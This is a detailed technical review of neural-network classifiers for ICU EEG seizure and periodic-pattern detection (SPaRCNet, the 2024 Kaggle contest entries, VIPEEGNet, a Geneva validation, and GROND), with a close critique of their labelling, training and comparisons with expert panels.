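The 2021 paper offers the best evidence that inherited labels are usually right, though its method spread labels more widely. A program sorted each of 97 intensive care recordings, which averaged about 30 hours, into clusters of similar stretches, with an average of 27 clusters per recording. Three experts labelled only the most typical two-second piece of each cluster, and the rest of the cluster inherited that label. Labelling took about five minutes per recording. Jing and colleagues then trained a simple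 classifier on the inherited labels alone and compared it with the experts on typical pieces from clusters it had not seen. It agreed with the experts 62.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% agreement among the experts themselves. If many inherited labels had been wrong, the classifier should have done worse.

This test is indirect, because no expert checked the inherited labels. The team also split the data by cluster instead of by patient, so parts of the same recording could appear in both the training and test data. Before scoring, whenever two experts agreed and the third differed only over whether a pattern was a seizure or LPD, GPD or LRDA, the team changed the third label to match, which raised the experts' agreement with each other.

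### What spreading does to the sample size

Label spreading gives a network more examples of a pattern, because two segments from one run of periodic discharges are never identical. It adds no information about how experts vote, which still comes from the 9,129 upper-tier segments.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for data that come in clumps. If n items fall into groups of average size m, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group, the data are worth about as much as

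n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. Here n is 71,982 and m is 7.9. If the segments in a stationary period were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the effective sample size would be 9,129. At ρ = 0.5 it would be about 16,200. When the items are test answers, ρ measures how far a network that gets one segment of a period right also gets the others right. It is probably close to 1, since the segments look alike by design and carry the same label.

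Jing and colleagues also spread labels in the test half, where this matters more than in the training half. The 35,740 test segments got their labels from roughly 4,500 segments that experts voted on, from 761 patients. Only 549 test segments are seizures. If spreading multiplied those at the average rate, their labels come from about 70 voted segments. The true number could well be higher, since seizures change quickly and their stationary periods are probably short.

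Treating all 35,740 segments as independent would make the margin of error too narrow by a factor of up to about 2.8, the square root of 7.9. The usual remedy is to resample whole patients when computing it. Jing and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times to get confidence intervals but do not specify whether they drew segments or patients. Spreading also gives long, stable patterns more weight than brief ones in the scores of both the network and the experts it is compared with.

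### Dividing the patients

A network can learn quirks of a particular patient's EEG, so testing it on other segments from the same patient would overstate its accuracy. Jing and colleagues therefore put all of each patient's data in either the training set or the test set. Of the 1,522 patients with upper-tier segments, 761 went into training and 761 into testing. The lower-tier segments, used only for training, come from the 1,950 patients outside the test set.

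A random split can still leave one side with more seizures or easier cases. To even things out, the developers measured how unlike the two halves were by adding up four gaps:

- the largest difference, over the six patterns, in the number of segments with that label;
- the largest difference in the experts' average sensitivity for a pattern;
- the same for their false-positive rate;
- the same for their positive predictive value.

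A program then picked one random patient from each half and calculated what the total would be if they were swapped. It swapped them only if the total fell. After about 500 rounds, the halves matched to within about 1% on each measure. They had 545 and 549 seizure segments, and the largest remaining gap in the counts was in GPD, with 10,040 against 9,737.

The last three gaps matter because experts disagree more on some segments than on others. If they were not balanced, one half might contain most of the hard cases. But the balancing also makes the test half closely resemble the training half, with the same hospital, raters, mix of patterns and level of disagreement. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would perform at a hospital where any of these differ.

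### Inside the network

SPaRCNet is a convolutional neural network. A convolution slides a short filter along the recording and computes a weighted sum of the nearby voltages at each position. Filters in the first layers can respond to simple features such as a sharp edge. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to patterns such as two sharp waves separated by a gap. Training adjusts the filters' weights until the network's output comes close to the labels.

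The particular design is a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the output of all the earlier layers in its block, and not only that of the layer just before. Fine detail therefore stays available to the later layers. According to the supplement, *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity*, the network has these parts:

1. Seven dense blocks, each with four layers, and two convolutions in each layer. After the convolutions comes an exponential linear unit, a function that leaves positive values alone and compresses negative ones. Without a step like this, the whole stack would reduce to one large weighted sum.
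2. Six transition blocks between the dense blocks. Each has one more convolution and a pooling step, which shortens the recording by averaging neighbouring values. If each pooling step halves the length, as is usual in DenseNets, 2,000 samples shrink to about 31 by the last block.
3. A layer that condenses the segment to 255 numbers.
4. A softmax layer, which turns six scores into six probabilities that add up to 1.

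Braindecode, an open-source library for EEG research, includes a version of the *SPARCNet* architecture without trained weights. Its default settings also differ from the original's. Both use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them, but Braindecode's version switches off 50% of units at a time, whereas the developers switched off 20%.

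The developers also used channel flipping, which adds a copy of each training segment with the left and right channels exchanged. The copy keeps its label because none of the six labels, including LPDs, depends on which side the pattern appears on. Flipping doubles the number of examples without adding patients or votes. It also stops the network from associating a pattern with one hemisphere just because more of the training patients had it there.

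### Two ways to write down a split vote

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is, and SPaRCNet's developers used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the share of the label that belongs to each pattern and q is the probability that the network gives it, then

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

with the sum running over the six patterns. Patterns with p = 0 contribute nothing. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

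Suppose ten experts vote on a segment, six for LPD, three for seizure and one for "other". A developer can give the network the vote shares as they stand (a soft label) or only the winner, with LPD at 1 and everything else at 0 (a hard label). Take two invented models, scored both ways:

| | LPD | Seizure | Other | KL against vote shares | KL against majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert votes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
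| Model A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Against the vote shares, model B scores 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = −0.24 + 0.54 + 0.07 = 0.36. The largest term, 0.54, comes from giving seizure 5% when 30% of the experts chose it. Against the majority label, only the LPD term counts, so model A scores −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and model B scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Model A therefore scores worse than model B on the majority label, even though its probabilities match the experts' vote shares exactly.

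KL divergence penalizes a model especially heavily for giving almost no probability to a class that experts voted for. If model B cut its seizure probability to 0.001 and moved the rest to "other", its score against the vote shares would rise from 0.36 to about 1.47.

A network trained on hard labels can still output intermediate probabilities, because majority labels vary among similar segments. Suppose that 60% of all experts would call a certain kind of segment LPD and 40% would call it seizure, and that ten randomly chosen experts vote on each example. LPD wins about 63% of the votes, seizure wins 17%, and 20% are ties. If ties are split evenly, 73% of these segments are labeled LPD, and a network trained on the hard labels learns to output about 0.73, while one trained on vote shares learns to output 0.60. If 80% of experts would say LPD, the two outputs are 0.98 and 0.80. The 0.98 is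 a fair estimate of the chance that a panel of ten would settle on LPD, but a clinician could easily take it to mean that seizure has been excluded, when one expert in five would call the segment a seizure.

Soft labels are crude when the panel is small. With three voters, a pattern's share of the vote can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Even with ten voters the shares are noisy, so a model that predicted the true vote probabilities would still have an average KL divergence above zero. The expected divergence from this noise alone is approximately (k − 1) / 2n, where n is the number of votes and k is the number of patterns that get a non-negligible share of them. For ten votes over three patterns, that is 0.1.

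SPaRCNet's developers used hard labels for every segment that experts had voted on, because they thought this was more likely to produce a model that predicts the correct label, which they defined as the consensus. They used soft labels where they had estimated the votes.

### Estimating the missing votes

Most lower-tier segments have only a handful of votes, so the developers estimated how all 20 experts would have voted on them. They based these estimates, called pseudo-labels, on how each expert had labelled similar segments.

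To measure similarity, they first trained a network on only the upper-tier training segments. They ran this network over all the training segments and kept the 255 numbers it produced for each one. An algorithm called UMAP then placed the segments on a flat map, with similar ones close together. For each expert, a program gave every segment the expert had not labelled the label of the nearest segment that the expert had labelled. Every segment then had 20 votes, some real and some copied. The program added any real votes from the other 104 raters and converted the totals into shares.

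Copying votes this way estimates how each expert would have voted, and it preserves the difference between experts who over-call a pattern and those who under-call it. But the copied votes are much less independent than 20 real ones, because they all depend on one map made by one network. If that network confuses two patterns, the copied votes of all 20 experts will reflect the confusion. When an expert has labelled 1,000 segments, those labels also have to provide votes for about 100,000, so each label is used for about 100 segments on average, and some of those will not be close neighbours.

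Jing and colleagues' published counts suggest that this made a large difference for seizures. The lower tier appears twice in the training data, once with its direct votes (111,095 segments) and once with pseudo-labels (103,818, largely the same segments):

| Label | Direct votes | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 20,866 (19%) | 3,305 (3%) |
| LPD | 15,553 (14%) | 17,338 (17%) |
| GPD | 16,228 (15%) | 16,983 (16%) |
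| LRDA | 16,180 (15%) | 12,515 (12%) |
| GRDA | 18,239 (16%) | 11,449 (11%) |
| Other | 24,029 (22%) | 42,228 (41%) |

The second set is missing 7,277 segments but has over 17,000 fewer seizures, so the pseudo-labels must have moved at least 10,000 segments out of the seizure category. The few people who labelled these segments may have called seizures too readily, and the pseudo-labels, which reflect the 20 experts' habits, may have corrected them. Or the first network, which had only 545 seizure segments to learn from before flipping, may have placed real seizures next to other patterns on the map. The counts fit both explanations, and only new expert votes on a sample of those segments could show which is right.

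### The order of training

| Stage | Data | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a first network | Upper tier, training half (36,242 segments) | Hard |
| 2. Build the map and create pseudo-labels | All training segments | None; this stage produces labels |
| 3. Train a second network | Lower tier twice, with direct votes and with pseudo-labels | Hard for direct votes, soft for pseudo-labels |
| 4. Continue training the second network | Upper tier, training half, again | Hard |

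Stage 4 produces SPaRCNet. In stage 3, the same segment can appear with two different labels, say 100% seizure from three direct votes and 30% seizure from the pseudo-labels, and minimising the average error pushes the network's output towards a value in between. Stage 4, usually called fine-tuning, uses the most reliable votes, so they have the final influence on the weights. It also uses hard labels, which push up the probability of the panel's verdict, as in the 0.73 and 0.98 above.

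To turn the six probabilities into one label, the developers used a rule that sometimes picks the runner-up, because they found that always picking the highest left the "other" category poorly calibrated. If the network gives 0.40 to seizure and 0.35 to LPD, and the threshold for that pair is 0.10, the label is LPD because seizure leads by less than the threshold. The developers allowed thresholds for 21 of the 30 ordered pairs, leaving out pairs that they did not expect readers to confuse, such as LPD and GRDA. Using only training data, they drew 10,000 random sets of thresholds and kept the one that brought the network's agreement with the majority closest to the experts' own. The final labels thus match typical expert behaviour more closely than the raw probabilities do, and a hospital that wanted more sensitivity to seizures could set different thresholds without retraining the network.

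### The two-stage recipe from the 2024 contest

In 2024 the group behind SPaRCNet put a large part of its data on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, and 2,767 teams entered. The training data came from 1,950 patients. Their mean age (47.73) and the number of women (963) exactly match those of SPaRCNet's lower-tier patients, so they are evidently the same people. Entrants had to predict the experts' vote shares and were scored by the KL divergence from them. This gave them a direct reason to train on soft labels, which SPaRCNet's developers had used only for pseudo-labels.

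The contest windows are clustered, as SPaRCNet's are. Bhatti, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Approaches for Harmful Brain Activity Detection*, count 106,800 labelled windows from 17,089 recordings, about six per recording. According to *Wave2Word* (2026), which uses the same data, each window is 50 seconds long and starts at its own offset within the recording. Splitting the windows at random would therefore put nearly the same EEG on both sides of the split. Bhatti and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, kept all of each patient's windows on one side.

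Each window has either one to seven votes or ten to 28, and the two groups differ in their mix of labels as well as in reliability. In Sun and colleagues' counts, seizure is the majority label in about 30% of the windows with few votes and 1.5% of those with many. Only 596 of the 20,933 seizure windows have ten or more votes. Small panels also look more unanimous, partly because each voter has more influence on the majority. On majority-seizure windows, 87.5% of individual votes were for seizure in the group with few votes, compared with 60.6% in the other group.

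The windows with many votes include almost no seizures to learn from, but a model trained on all the windows would predict seizures far too often on the hidden test windows, which all had at least ten votes. Many contestants therefore trained on all the windows first and then fine-tuned on those with many votes, which is the order of SPaRCNet's last two stages without the pseudo-labels. The model learns what the patterns look like in the first stage, and the second stage corrects how often it predicts each pattern and how much disagreement it predicts among the experts.

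Sun and colleagues' training procedure is typical. The model first made 15 passes through the data, with each window weighted in proportion to its number of voters. It then made five more passes at a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters), using only the windows with ten or more votes, all weighted equally.

Bhatti and colleagues ran the stages in the opposite order. They started with five passes over the windows with many votes, then trained for 15 on the full set, giving less weight to windows with fewer votes. They credit this staging for their two best models. But those models also had more kinds of input than the single-stage ones and trained for 20 passes instead of four or five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging or show which order is better.

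### Turning EEG into a picture

Networks that classify photographs can start from weights already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures. EEG has no comparable collection with expert labels. Many contest teams worked around this by converting the EEG into spectrograms and giving those to an image network. Sun and colleagues argue that such fixed conversions discard information, and their model, VIPEEGNet, learns its own conversion.

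The model takes all 50 seconds of the recording, which at 200 samples a second is 10,000 voltages for each of 16 channels. It cuts each channel into 1,000 pieces of ten samples (a twentieth of a second) and computes ten different weighted averages of each piece. Stacking the averages gives an image 1,000 points wide and 160 high, with ten rows for each channel. The model does this three times with separate sets of weights, to make the red, green and blue layers of a colour image. Training adjusts the weights, but those in each average must stay positive and add up to 1.

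Each colour layer holds 160,000 numbers, as many as the original recording, so the conversion can keep all the information if the ten averages differ enough from one another. A run of periodic discharges probably appears in the picture as a row of evenly spaced marks, across all the channels if the pattern is generalized and across half of them if it is lateralized. A network trained on photographs can already detect this kind of texture.

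VIPEEGNet feeds the picture into EfficientNetV2-B3, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. It keeps only the part of the network's output that corresponds to the middle of the 50 seconds, averages it and produces six probabilities. This mimics the raters, who saw the surrounding EEG but labelled only the centre. The surrounding EEG can still affect the probabilities, because filters deep in the network cover long stretches of the picture.

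Sun and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time and measured the KL divergence from the vote shares, where lower is better. The full model scored 0.216. Without the conversion to a picture it scored 0.275, and without the ImageNet weights it scored 0.258. Removing the focus on the middle section raised the score only to 0.226, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The finished model nearly matched the winning entry's score on the contest's hidden test, using 49 million adjustable weights compared with 1,762 million in the winner's 30 networks.

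## Tests against the expert majority on held-out recordings

*Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of automated seizure detection across 93 datasets, with a pooled sensitivity of 96%, a false-positive rate of 3% and an AUROC of 0.99. The reviewers advise caution because the studies differed in their patients and in how common seizures were, and some may have used EEG from the same patient for both training and testing. The pooled figures also don't show how a specialist would have done on the same recordings. SPaRCNet's developers made that comparison on 35,740 test segments from 761 patients whose EEG was not used for training.

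### Twenty experts, one at a time

Jing and colleagues took their 20 experts in turn. For each one, they:

1. scored the expert against the consensus of the other 19, which gave one operating point for each pattern;
2. drew SPaRCNet's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, its sensitivity at every possible false-positive rate, against the same consensus;
3. counted the expert as beaten if the curve passed above the expert's point.

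They then did the same with the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. SPaRCNet has a full curve because it outputs probabilities, to which a user can apply any threshold. Each expert has a single point because they gave only labels.

If an expert finds 52% of seizures and wrongly flags 7% of the other segments, SPaRCNet beats that expert by finding more than 52% of seizures at a threshold where it also wrongly flags 7%. For an expert who wrongly flags only 2%, the comparison uses a stricter threshold. This fairly tests how well a classifier separates the patterns. But a hospital has to fix one threshold in advance, and the comparison doesn't show how SPaRCNet would do at any particular threshold.

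The experts' own average scores on the test segments were modest:

| Pattern | Share of test segments | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 1.5% | 52% | 7% | 17% |
| LPD | 21.2% | 68% | 7% | 74% |
| GPD | 27.2% | 67% | 4% | 88% |
| LRDA | 16.6% | 54% | 7% | 62% |
| GRDA | 14.2% | 61% | 7% | 62% |
| Other | 19.2% | 50% | 16% | 49% (training half) |

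The last figure comes from the training half because the published test figure of 5% must be a misprint, given that individual experts ranged from 28% to 78%.

The average expert missed nearly half of the seizures that the other 19 recognised, and when an expert called a segment a seizure, the others usually disagreed. Individual experts found anywhere from 23% to 87% of the seizures. Positive predictive value was low mostly because seizures were rare. An expert with the average sensitivity and false-positive rate who read the whole test set would correctly flag about 285 of its 549 seizures and wrongly flag about 2,460 other segments, giving a positive predictive value of 10%. The reported average is higher, at 17%, probably because a few cautious experts did much better than the rest (the best reached 47%).

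The non-seizures in this test were also unusually hard to classify, because about four in five showed periodic or rhythmic patterns, which are much rarer in ordinary recordings. Jing and colleagues nonetheless call their sample representative. On ordinary recordings, experts and SPaRCNet would probably raise fewer false alarms per segment, and seizures might be rarer or more common depending on the patients.

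### Superior, noninferior and neither

This table gives the share of the 20 experts that SPaRCNet beat, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Pattern | ROC curve | Precision-recall curve | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 45% (40–55) | 50% (40–55) | 95% |
| LPD | 20% (20–30) | 35% (30–40) | 100% |
| GPD | 50% (50–55) | 50% (45–50) | 95% |
| LRDA | 75% (75–80) | 90% (85–95) | 100% |
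| GRDA | 55% (45–65) | 70% (60–75) | 100% |
| Other | 40% (35–40) | 45% (40–50) | 80% |

Jing and colleagues call SPaRCNet "superior" to experts on a measure if the lower confidence limit exceeds 50%, and "noninferior" if it exceeds 20%. They report that on the ROC curve it is superior for GPD and LRDA and noninferior for the other four labels. But the lower limits are exactly 50% for GPD and exactly 20% for LPD, so neither exceeds its threshold. Rounding is unlikely to explain this, because any share of the 20 experts is a multiple of 5%. By the paper's definitions, SPaRCNet is superior on the ROC curve only for LRDA, noninferior for seizure, GPD, GRDA and "other", and neither for LPD. The precision-recall claims do meet the definitions, with SPaRCNet superior for LRDA and GRDA and noninferior for the rest.

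The 20% threshold is also lenient, because a classifier could rank below 15 of the 20 experts and still count as noninferior. If SPaRCNet were another member of the panel, it should beat about half of the others. A more natural test would therefore check whether the share of experts it beats falls clearly below 50%, as it does for LPD on both curves.

The confidence intervals are too narrow for a claim about experts in general, because they come from resampling the test data with the same 20 experts every time. If one treats those experts as a sample of all EEG specialists, beating nine of the 20 is compatible with beating anywhere from 23% to 68% of specialists.

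Jing and colleagues conclude that SPaRCNet identifies these patterns "better than typical clinical experts". The results support this claim for LRDA, and for GRDA on the precision-recall curve. For seizures, the label that matters most for treatment, SPaRCNet performed about as well as a typical panel member.

### What beating half the experts means

The share of experts that SPaRCNet beats ranks it against them but does not measure how far its performance is from theirs. In the agreement study, the experts' operating points lay close to a single curve. SPaRCNet would beat nearly all of them if its curve ran just above that one and almost none if it ran just below, though a clinician might never notice the difference. Its 20% for LPD could therefore reflect a small deficit. It would help to know how many more or fewer LPDs it finds than the average expert at the same false-positive rate.

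A program can score higher than the experts whose votes decide what is correct. SPaRCNet's supplement explains this with an invented example in which three raters sort five cases into two classes. Each rater sometimes disagrees with the other two, so measured against the majority, the raters score 80%, 80% and 40%. A program that has learned to reproduce the majority answer scores 100% without any knowledge the raters lack, because it avoids their individual deviations from the majority.

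This advantage is large when experts disagree as much as they do here. Suppose 60% of experts would call a segment LPD, 30% would call it seizure and 10% would call it "other". Two experts chosen at random agree 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), while a program that always gives the most common answer agrees with a random expert 60% of the time. Such a program is useful, since a consistent reader with average habits is probably better than an expert picked at random from a varied group. But a classifier can be "better than experts" in this sense and still make every mistake they have in common.

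SPaRCNet had a further advantage, because the 20 experts whose votes it trained on also defined the correct answers in the test. It learned where this panel tends to set the boundaries between EEG patterns, and would probably score a little lower against a different panel.

Jing and colleagues converted θ, their measure of how far a reader over-calls or under-calls a pattern, into a calibration index from −100 (never calls the pattern) to 100 (always calls it). For seizures, individual experts ranged from −64 to 24, and SPaRCNet was closer to zero than 95% of them. One would expect this, because SPaRCNet trained on the pooled votes and its developers tuned its decision rule, on the training data, to agree with the majority about as often as experts do.

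The index shows that SPaRCNet neither over-calls nor under-calls relative to the panel. Because it is computed from SPaRCNet's final labels, not the probabilities behind them, it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense or show whether those probabilities are accurate, which a clinician reading them would need to know.

### The limits its developers state

Jing and colleagues point out that a clinical tool would have to subdivide the "other" category, at least so that staff know when an electrode has come loose. That category includes normal EEG, artefact and burst suppression (bursts of activity separated by near-flat stretches). SPaRCNet also doesn't identify where a seizure starts or the frequency and shape of periodic discharges.

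Because the test used isolated segments, it can't measure how many false alarms SPaRCNet would raise per hour or how quickly it would detect a seizure. Measuring either requires continuous recordings that several experts have labelled from start to finish. In a preliminary experiment on 15 continuous EEGs, one expert using SPaRCNet's labels reviewed twelve hours of recording in an average of 2.1 minutes. For each recording, the expert accepted or replaced the labels of 50 clusters of similar segments. The experiment measured review time but not what the expert missed. For now, Jing and colleagues want experts to review and confirm the output, though their long-term aim is to remove the need for expert review.

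They also argue that SPaRCNet supports the idea of a continuum between seizures and other patterns. They placed 180,000 segments on a flat map, with segments that received similar probabilities close together. The map looks like a starfish, with "other" in the middle and one arm for each of the five patterns. Along each arm, the EEG changes gradually from textbook examples at the tip to vague ones near the middle. This is weak evidence about the brain because the map's inputs are SPaRCNet's own probabilities. Training pushes those towards six extremes with smooth transitions between them, so a similar shape would appear even if the underlying patterns were quite distinct. VIPEEGNet's output, plotted with another method, also forms a starfish.

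### The 2024 contest

The Kaggle contest let thousands of people try to improve on this work. Its 2,767 teams, with 3,507 participants from 113 countries, submitted programs that ran on hidden EEG segments from patients who did not appear in the training data. The site used 35% of the hidden data for a public score that teams could see during the contest, and the other 65% for the private score that decided the ranking. Sun and colleagues list the leading scores (KL divergence, so lower is better) beside their own:

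| Entry | Public score | Private score | Adjustable weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Sony (1st) | 0.2161 | 0.2723 | 1,762 |
| VIPEEGNet | 0.2233 | 0.2725 | 49 |
| Holiday (2nd) | 0.2243 | 0.2738 | 283 |
| Nvidia/DD (3rd) | 0.2255 | 0.2741 | 274 |
| Aillis & GO & bilzard (4th) | 0.2186 | 0.2760 | 929 |
| KTMUD (5th) | 0.2259 | 0.2762 | not given |
| 16th place | 0.2377 | 0.2946 | 21 |
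| 139th place | 0.2849 | 0.3534 | not given |

Sun and colleagues scored VIPEEGNet the same way and describe it as second because its score falls between those of the first- and second-placed teams, but it has no official place.

A private score of 0.27, measured as average KL divergence, is respectable but leaves room for error. Sampling noise in the votes can account for about 0.1 of it. For comparison, a model that gave every label a probability of one sixth would score 0.89 on a segment with six votes for LPD, three for seizure and one for "other". By Pinsker's inequality, a score of 0.27 means that the model misplaces at most about 37 percentage points of probability per segment on average. The true figure is probably lower.

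The contest can't show whether any entry reached expert level, because its scores only rank programs against one another and nobody has scored a human reader the same way. An expert who gives one label in effect gives every other label a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite whenever even one colleague voted differently.

The leading teams' scores are also very close, with only 0.004 between first and fifth place. All of the top five entries and VIPEEGNet did worse on the private data than on the public data, by 0.05 to 0.06. Since the scores all dropped by about the same amount, the private data probably contained harder segments. The choice of test patients therefore affected scores more than ten times as much as the choice among the top five programs. The ranking also differed on the public data, where the fourth-placed team came second.

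That is a large shift between two portions of data from the same source. Sun and colleagues call the contest result "external validation", but that term means testing on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. The training and hidden segments both came from Massachusetts General Hospital, and the same research group organised the labelling. Hiding the test labels still helps because it stops developers from tuning their programs to the answers, but it doesn't show how the programs would perform if the equipment, the mix of patients or the voting habits changed. A growing number of models, such as *Wave2Word*, rely on this dataset and share this limitation.

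### VIPEEGNet on segments with few votes and many

Because the contest returns only one overall score, Sun and colleagues used the training patients to measure accuracy for each EEG pattern. They split the patients into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. Each time, they kept the weights that did best on the held-out group, so the results probably overstate accuracy a little.

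On segments with at least ten votes, VIPEEGNet's AUROC was 0.972 for seizure and GPD, 0.962 for LPD, 0.949 for GRDA, 0.938 for LRDA and 0.930 for "other". Its final labels look much weaker. Each table cell gives sensitivity, then positive predictive value, in percent, against the majority label.

| Pattern | Experts, 10–28 votes | VIPEEGNet, 10–28 votes | Experts, 1–7 votes | VIPEEGNet, 1–7 votes |
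|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 60.6 / 51.8 | 57.7 / 68.2 | 87.5 / 96.9 | 63.7 / 90.5 |
| LPD | 71.3 / 76.6 | 80.3 / 77.5 | 78.7 / 85.0 | 74.0 / 75.5 |
| GPD | 69.3 / 71.2 | 73.8 / 80.4 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 73.6 / 78.3 |
| LRDA | 54.4 / 37.0 | 36.8 / 55.6 | 77.2 / 66.4 | 32.2 / 56.9 |
| GRDA | 57.3 / 45.8 | 40.7 / 63.0 | 90.7 / 85.7 | 64.6 / 76.8 |
| Other | 78.1 / 83.3 | 88.2 / 79.6 | 89.3 / 81.0 | 91.2 / 65.5 |

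VIPEEGNet found only 36.8% of LRDA segments despite an AUROC of 0.938 for that pattern. AUROC measures how well the LRDA probabilities rank segments, but a segment is labeled LRDA only if LRDA is the most probable of the six classes, and VIPEEGNet often rated "other" as more probable.

On segments with many votes, Sun and colleagues describe VIPEEGNet's performance as similar to that of human experts. For LPD and GPD, its sensitivity and positive predictive value were both higher than the experts'. It found slightly fewer seizures but was right more often when it flagged one. For the two rhythmic patterns, its sensitivity was about 17 percentage points below the experts' and its positive predictive value about 18 points above. One operating point per reader isn't enough to tell whether VIPEEGNet is worse at recognising rhythmic patterns or only has a higher threshold for labelling them.

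VIPEEGNet's seizure sensitivity was similar on segments with few votes (64%) and on those with 10–28 votes (58%). The experts' sensitivity was higher on the few-vote segments, at 88%. Sun and colleagues counted each expert's own vote in the majority, which inflates the experts' scores most in small panels, so the columns for 10–28 votes are the better guide to how the model compares with experts. The few-vote group may also contain clearer seizures, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

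Experts' scores also differ between papers. About 1.5% of segments are seizures in both the SPaRCNet test set and Sun and colleagues' many-vote group, yet the experts' positive predictive value for seizure is 17% in one and 52% in the other. Counting each expert's own vote explains part of the gap, and the studies also used different segments and different ways of averaging. A classifier with a positive predictive value of 40% would score far above the experts in one study and below them in the other. A claim of expert-level performance is only meaningful if the experts and the program were scored on the same segments in the same way.

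### A smaller network, and a short test in Geneva

Degano, Quintard and colleagues (2025), in *ICU-EEG Pattern Detection by a Convolutional Neural Network*, used the contest data to train EfficientNet-B0, an image network small enough for an ordinary hospital laptop. They converted each 50-second window into eight spectrograms, one for each chain of electrodes in two montages, and joined them into one image as input. They tested the network on 918 segments from 201 patients held out of training.

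| Pattern | Share of segments | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 19% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 75% | 6% |
| LPD | 18% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 68% | 7% |
| GPD | 11% | 0.94 | 0.73 | 64% | 3% |
| LRDA | 8% | 0.87 | 0.29 | 55% | 11% |
| GRDA | 11% | 0.89 | 0.53 | 22% | 1% |
| Other | 33% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 75% | 14% |

The network had an AUROC of 0.87 for LRDA but low precision. At a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 11%, only about three in ten of the segments it labelled LRDA were LRDA. Degano and colleagues warn that this could produce enough false alarms to make staff stop trusting the tool. They found that the network's internal representation separated periodic from rhythmic patterns well but hardly encoded which side of the head a pattern was on. They attribute this partly to delta activity's tendency to spread widely over the scalp.

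The network was well calibrated in the usual sense, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 2.7%.

Degano and colleagues say they kept only entries with at least 20 votes, but this is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' count of the same dataset. Degano and colleagues' training and test sets together have about 1,400 seizure segments from 1,601 patients, whereas Sun and colleagues found only 596 seizure segments with at least ten votes, and only 1,063 patients with any segment that had that many. Perhaps Degano and colleagues added up the votes from overlapping windows of one recording. If so, many of their labels rest on small panels, and the high share of seizures (19%) makes the seizure AUPRC of 0.84 easier to reach than it would be on SPaRCNet's test set.

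They also tested the network on recordings from their own hospital in Geneva, which had supplied none of the training data. The test covered 135 seizures in 14 patients, with start times that specialists marked by consensus. With a threshold tuned for sensitivity, the network flagged 76% of seizures 20 seconds after onset, 84% at 30 seconds and 89% at 50 seconds. It also raised a false flag about 20% of the time in the moments just before a seizure. Its ordinary decision rule reduced false flags to between 1% and 4%, but the network then flagged only 60% of seizures at 30 seconds.

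The reported detection times may understate the real delay. The network was trained to label the middle of a 50-second window, and if Degano and colleagues centred the window the same way in Geneva, a label for 30 seconds after onset needs EEG up to 55 seconds after onset. They also selected patients for having seizures and tested only the minute or so around each seizure, so the 20% false-flag rate can't be converted into false alarms over a day of monitoring. They did not test the network on periodic or rhythmic patterns in the Geneva recordings.

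### Describing a pattern as well as naming it

*GROND* (Jing, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that adds some of the details a six-way label omits, including a pattern's frequency and location. The system takes a ten-second segment that someone has already labelled LPD, GPD, LRDA or GRDA and writes a short description in ACNS terms, such as "LPD, left-sided, at 1.5 Hz, left frontotemporal predominant".

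For periodic discharges, a small neural network first estimates how likely each channel is to contain them, and comparing the two hemispheres gives the side. A second network scores how much each instant looks like a discharge. An algorithm then picks the sequence of instants that best combines high scores with roughly regular spacing, and the typical gap between discharges gives the frequency. Building in the assumption of regular spacing was essential. A network trained to find the discharge times directly from the 657 labelled segments had an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value, where 1 is perfect) of 0.006, compared with 0.817 for the combined method.

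GROND analyzes rhythmic delta activity without a trained network. It filters the signal to slow frequencies, estimates the rhythm's rate, then filters again in a narrow band around that rate and estimates it again. It usually treats the side with the stronger rhythm as dominant.

Jing and colleagues tested GROND by giving four specialists 200 segments of each pattern. Three had played no part in developing GROND, and the fourth had labelled most of its training data. The table shows how well the specialists agreed with one another and with GROND. For frequency, it gives the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when readers' numbers match perfectly, and for the side of the head, it gives kappa.

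| Feature | Experts with each other | GROND with experts |
|---|---|---|
| LPD frequency | 0.897 | 0.931 |
| GPD frequency | 0.973 | 0.980 |
| GRDA frequency | 0.946 | 0.926 |
| LRDA frequency | 0.903 | 0.848 |
| LPD side | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| LRDA side | 0.993 | 0.961 |

Only the difference for LPD frequency is statistically significant, and it favours GROND. Jing and colleagues describe the other results as indistinguishable from expert agreement. The evidence for this is weak for LRDA frequency, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.195 below the experts to 0.036 above. GROND's average error in hertz was also significantly larger than the experts' for both rhythmic patterns, but the offset of about 0.05 Hz is too small to matter except near a boundary.

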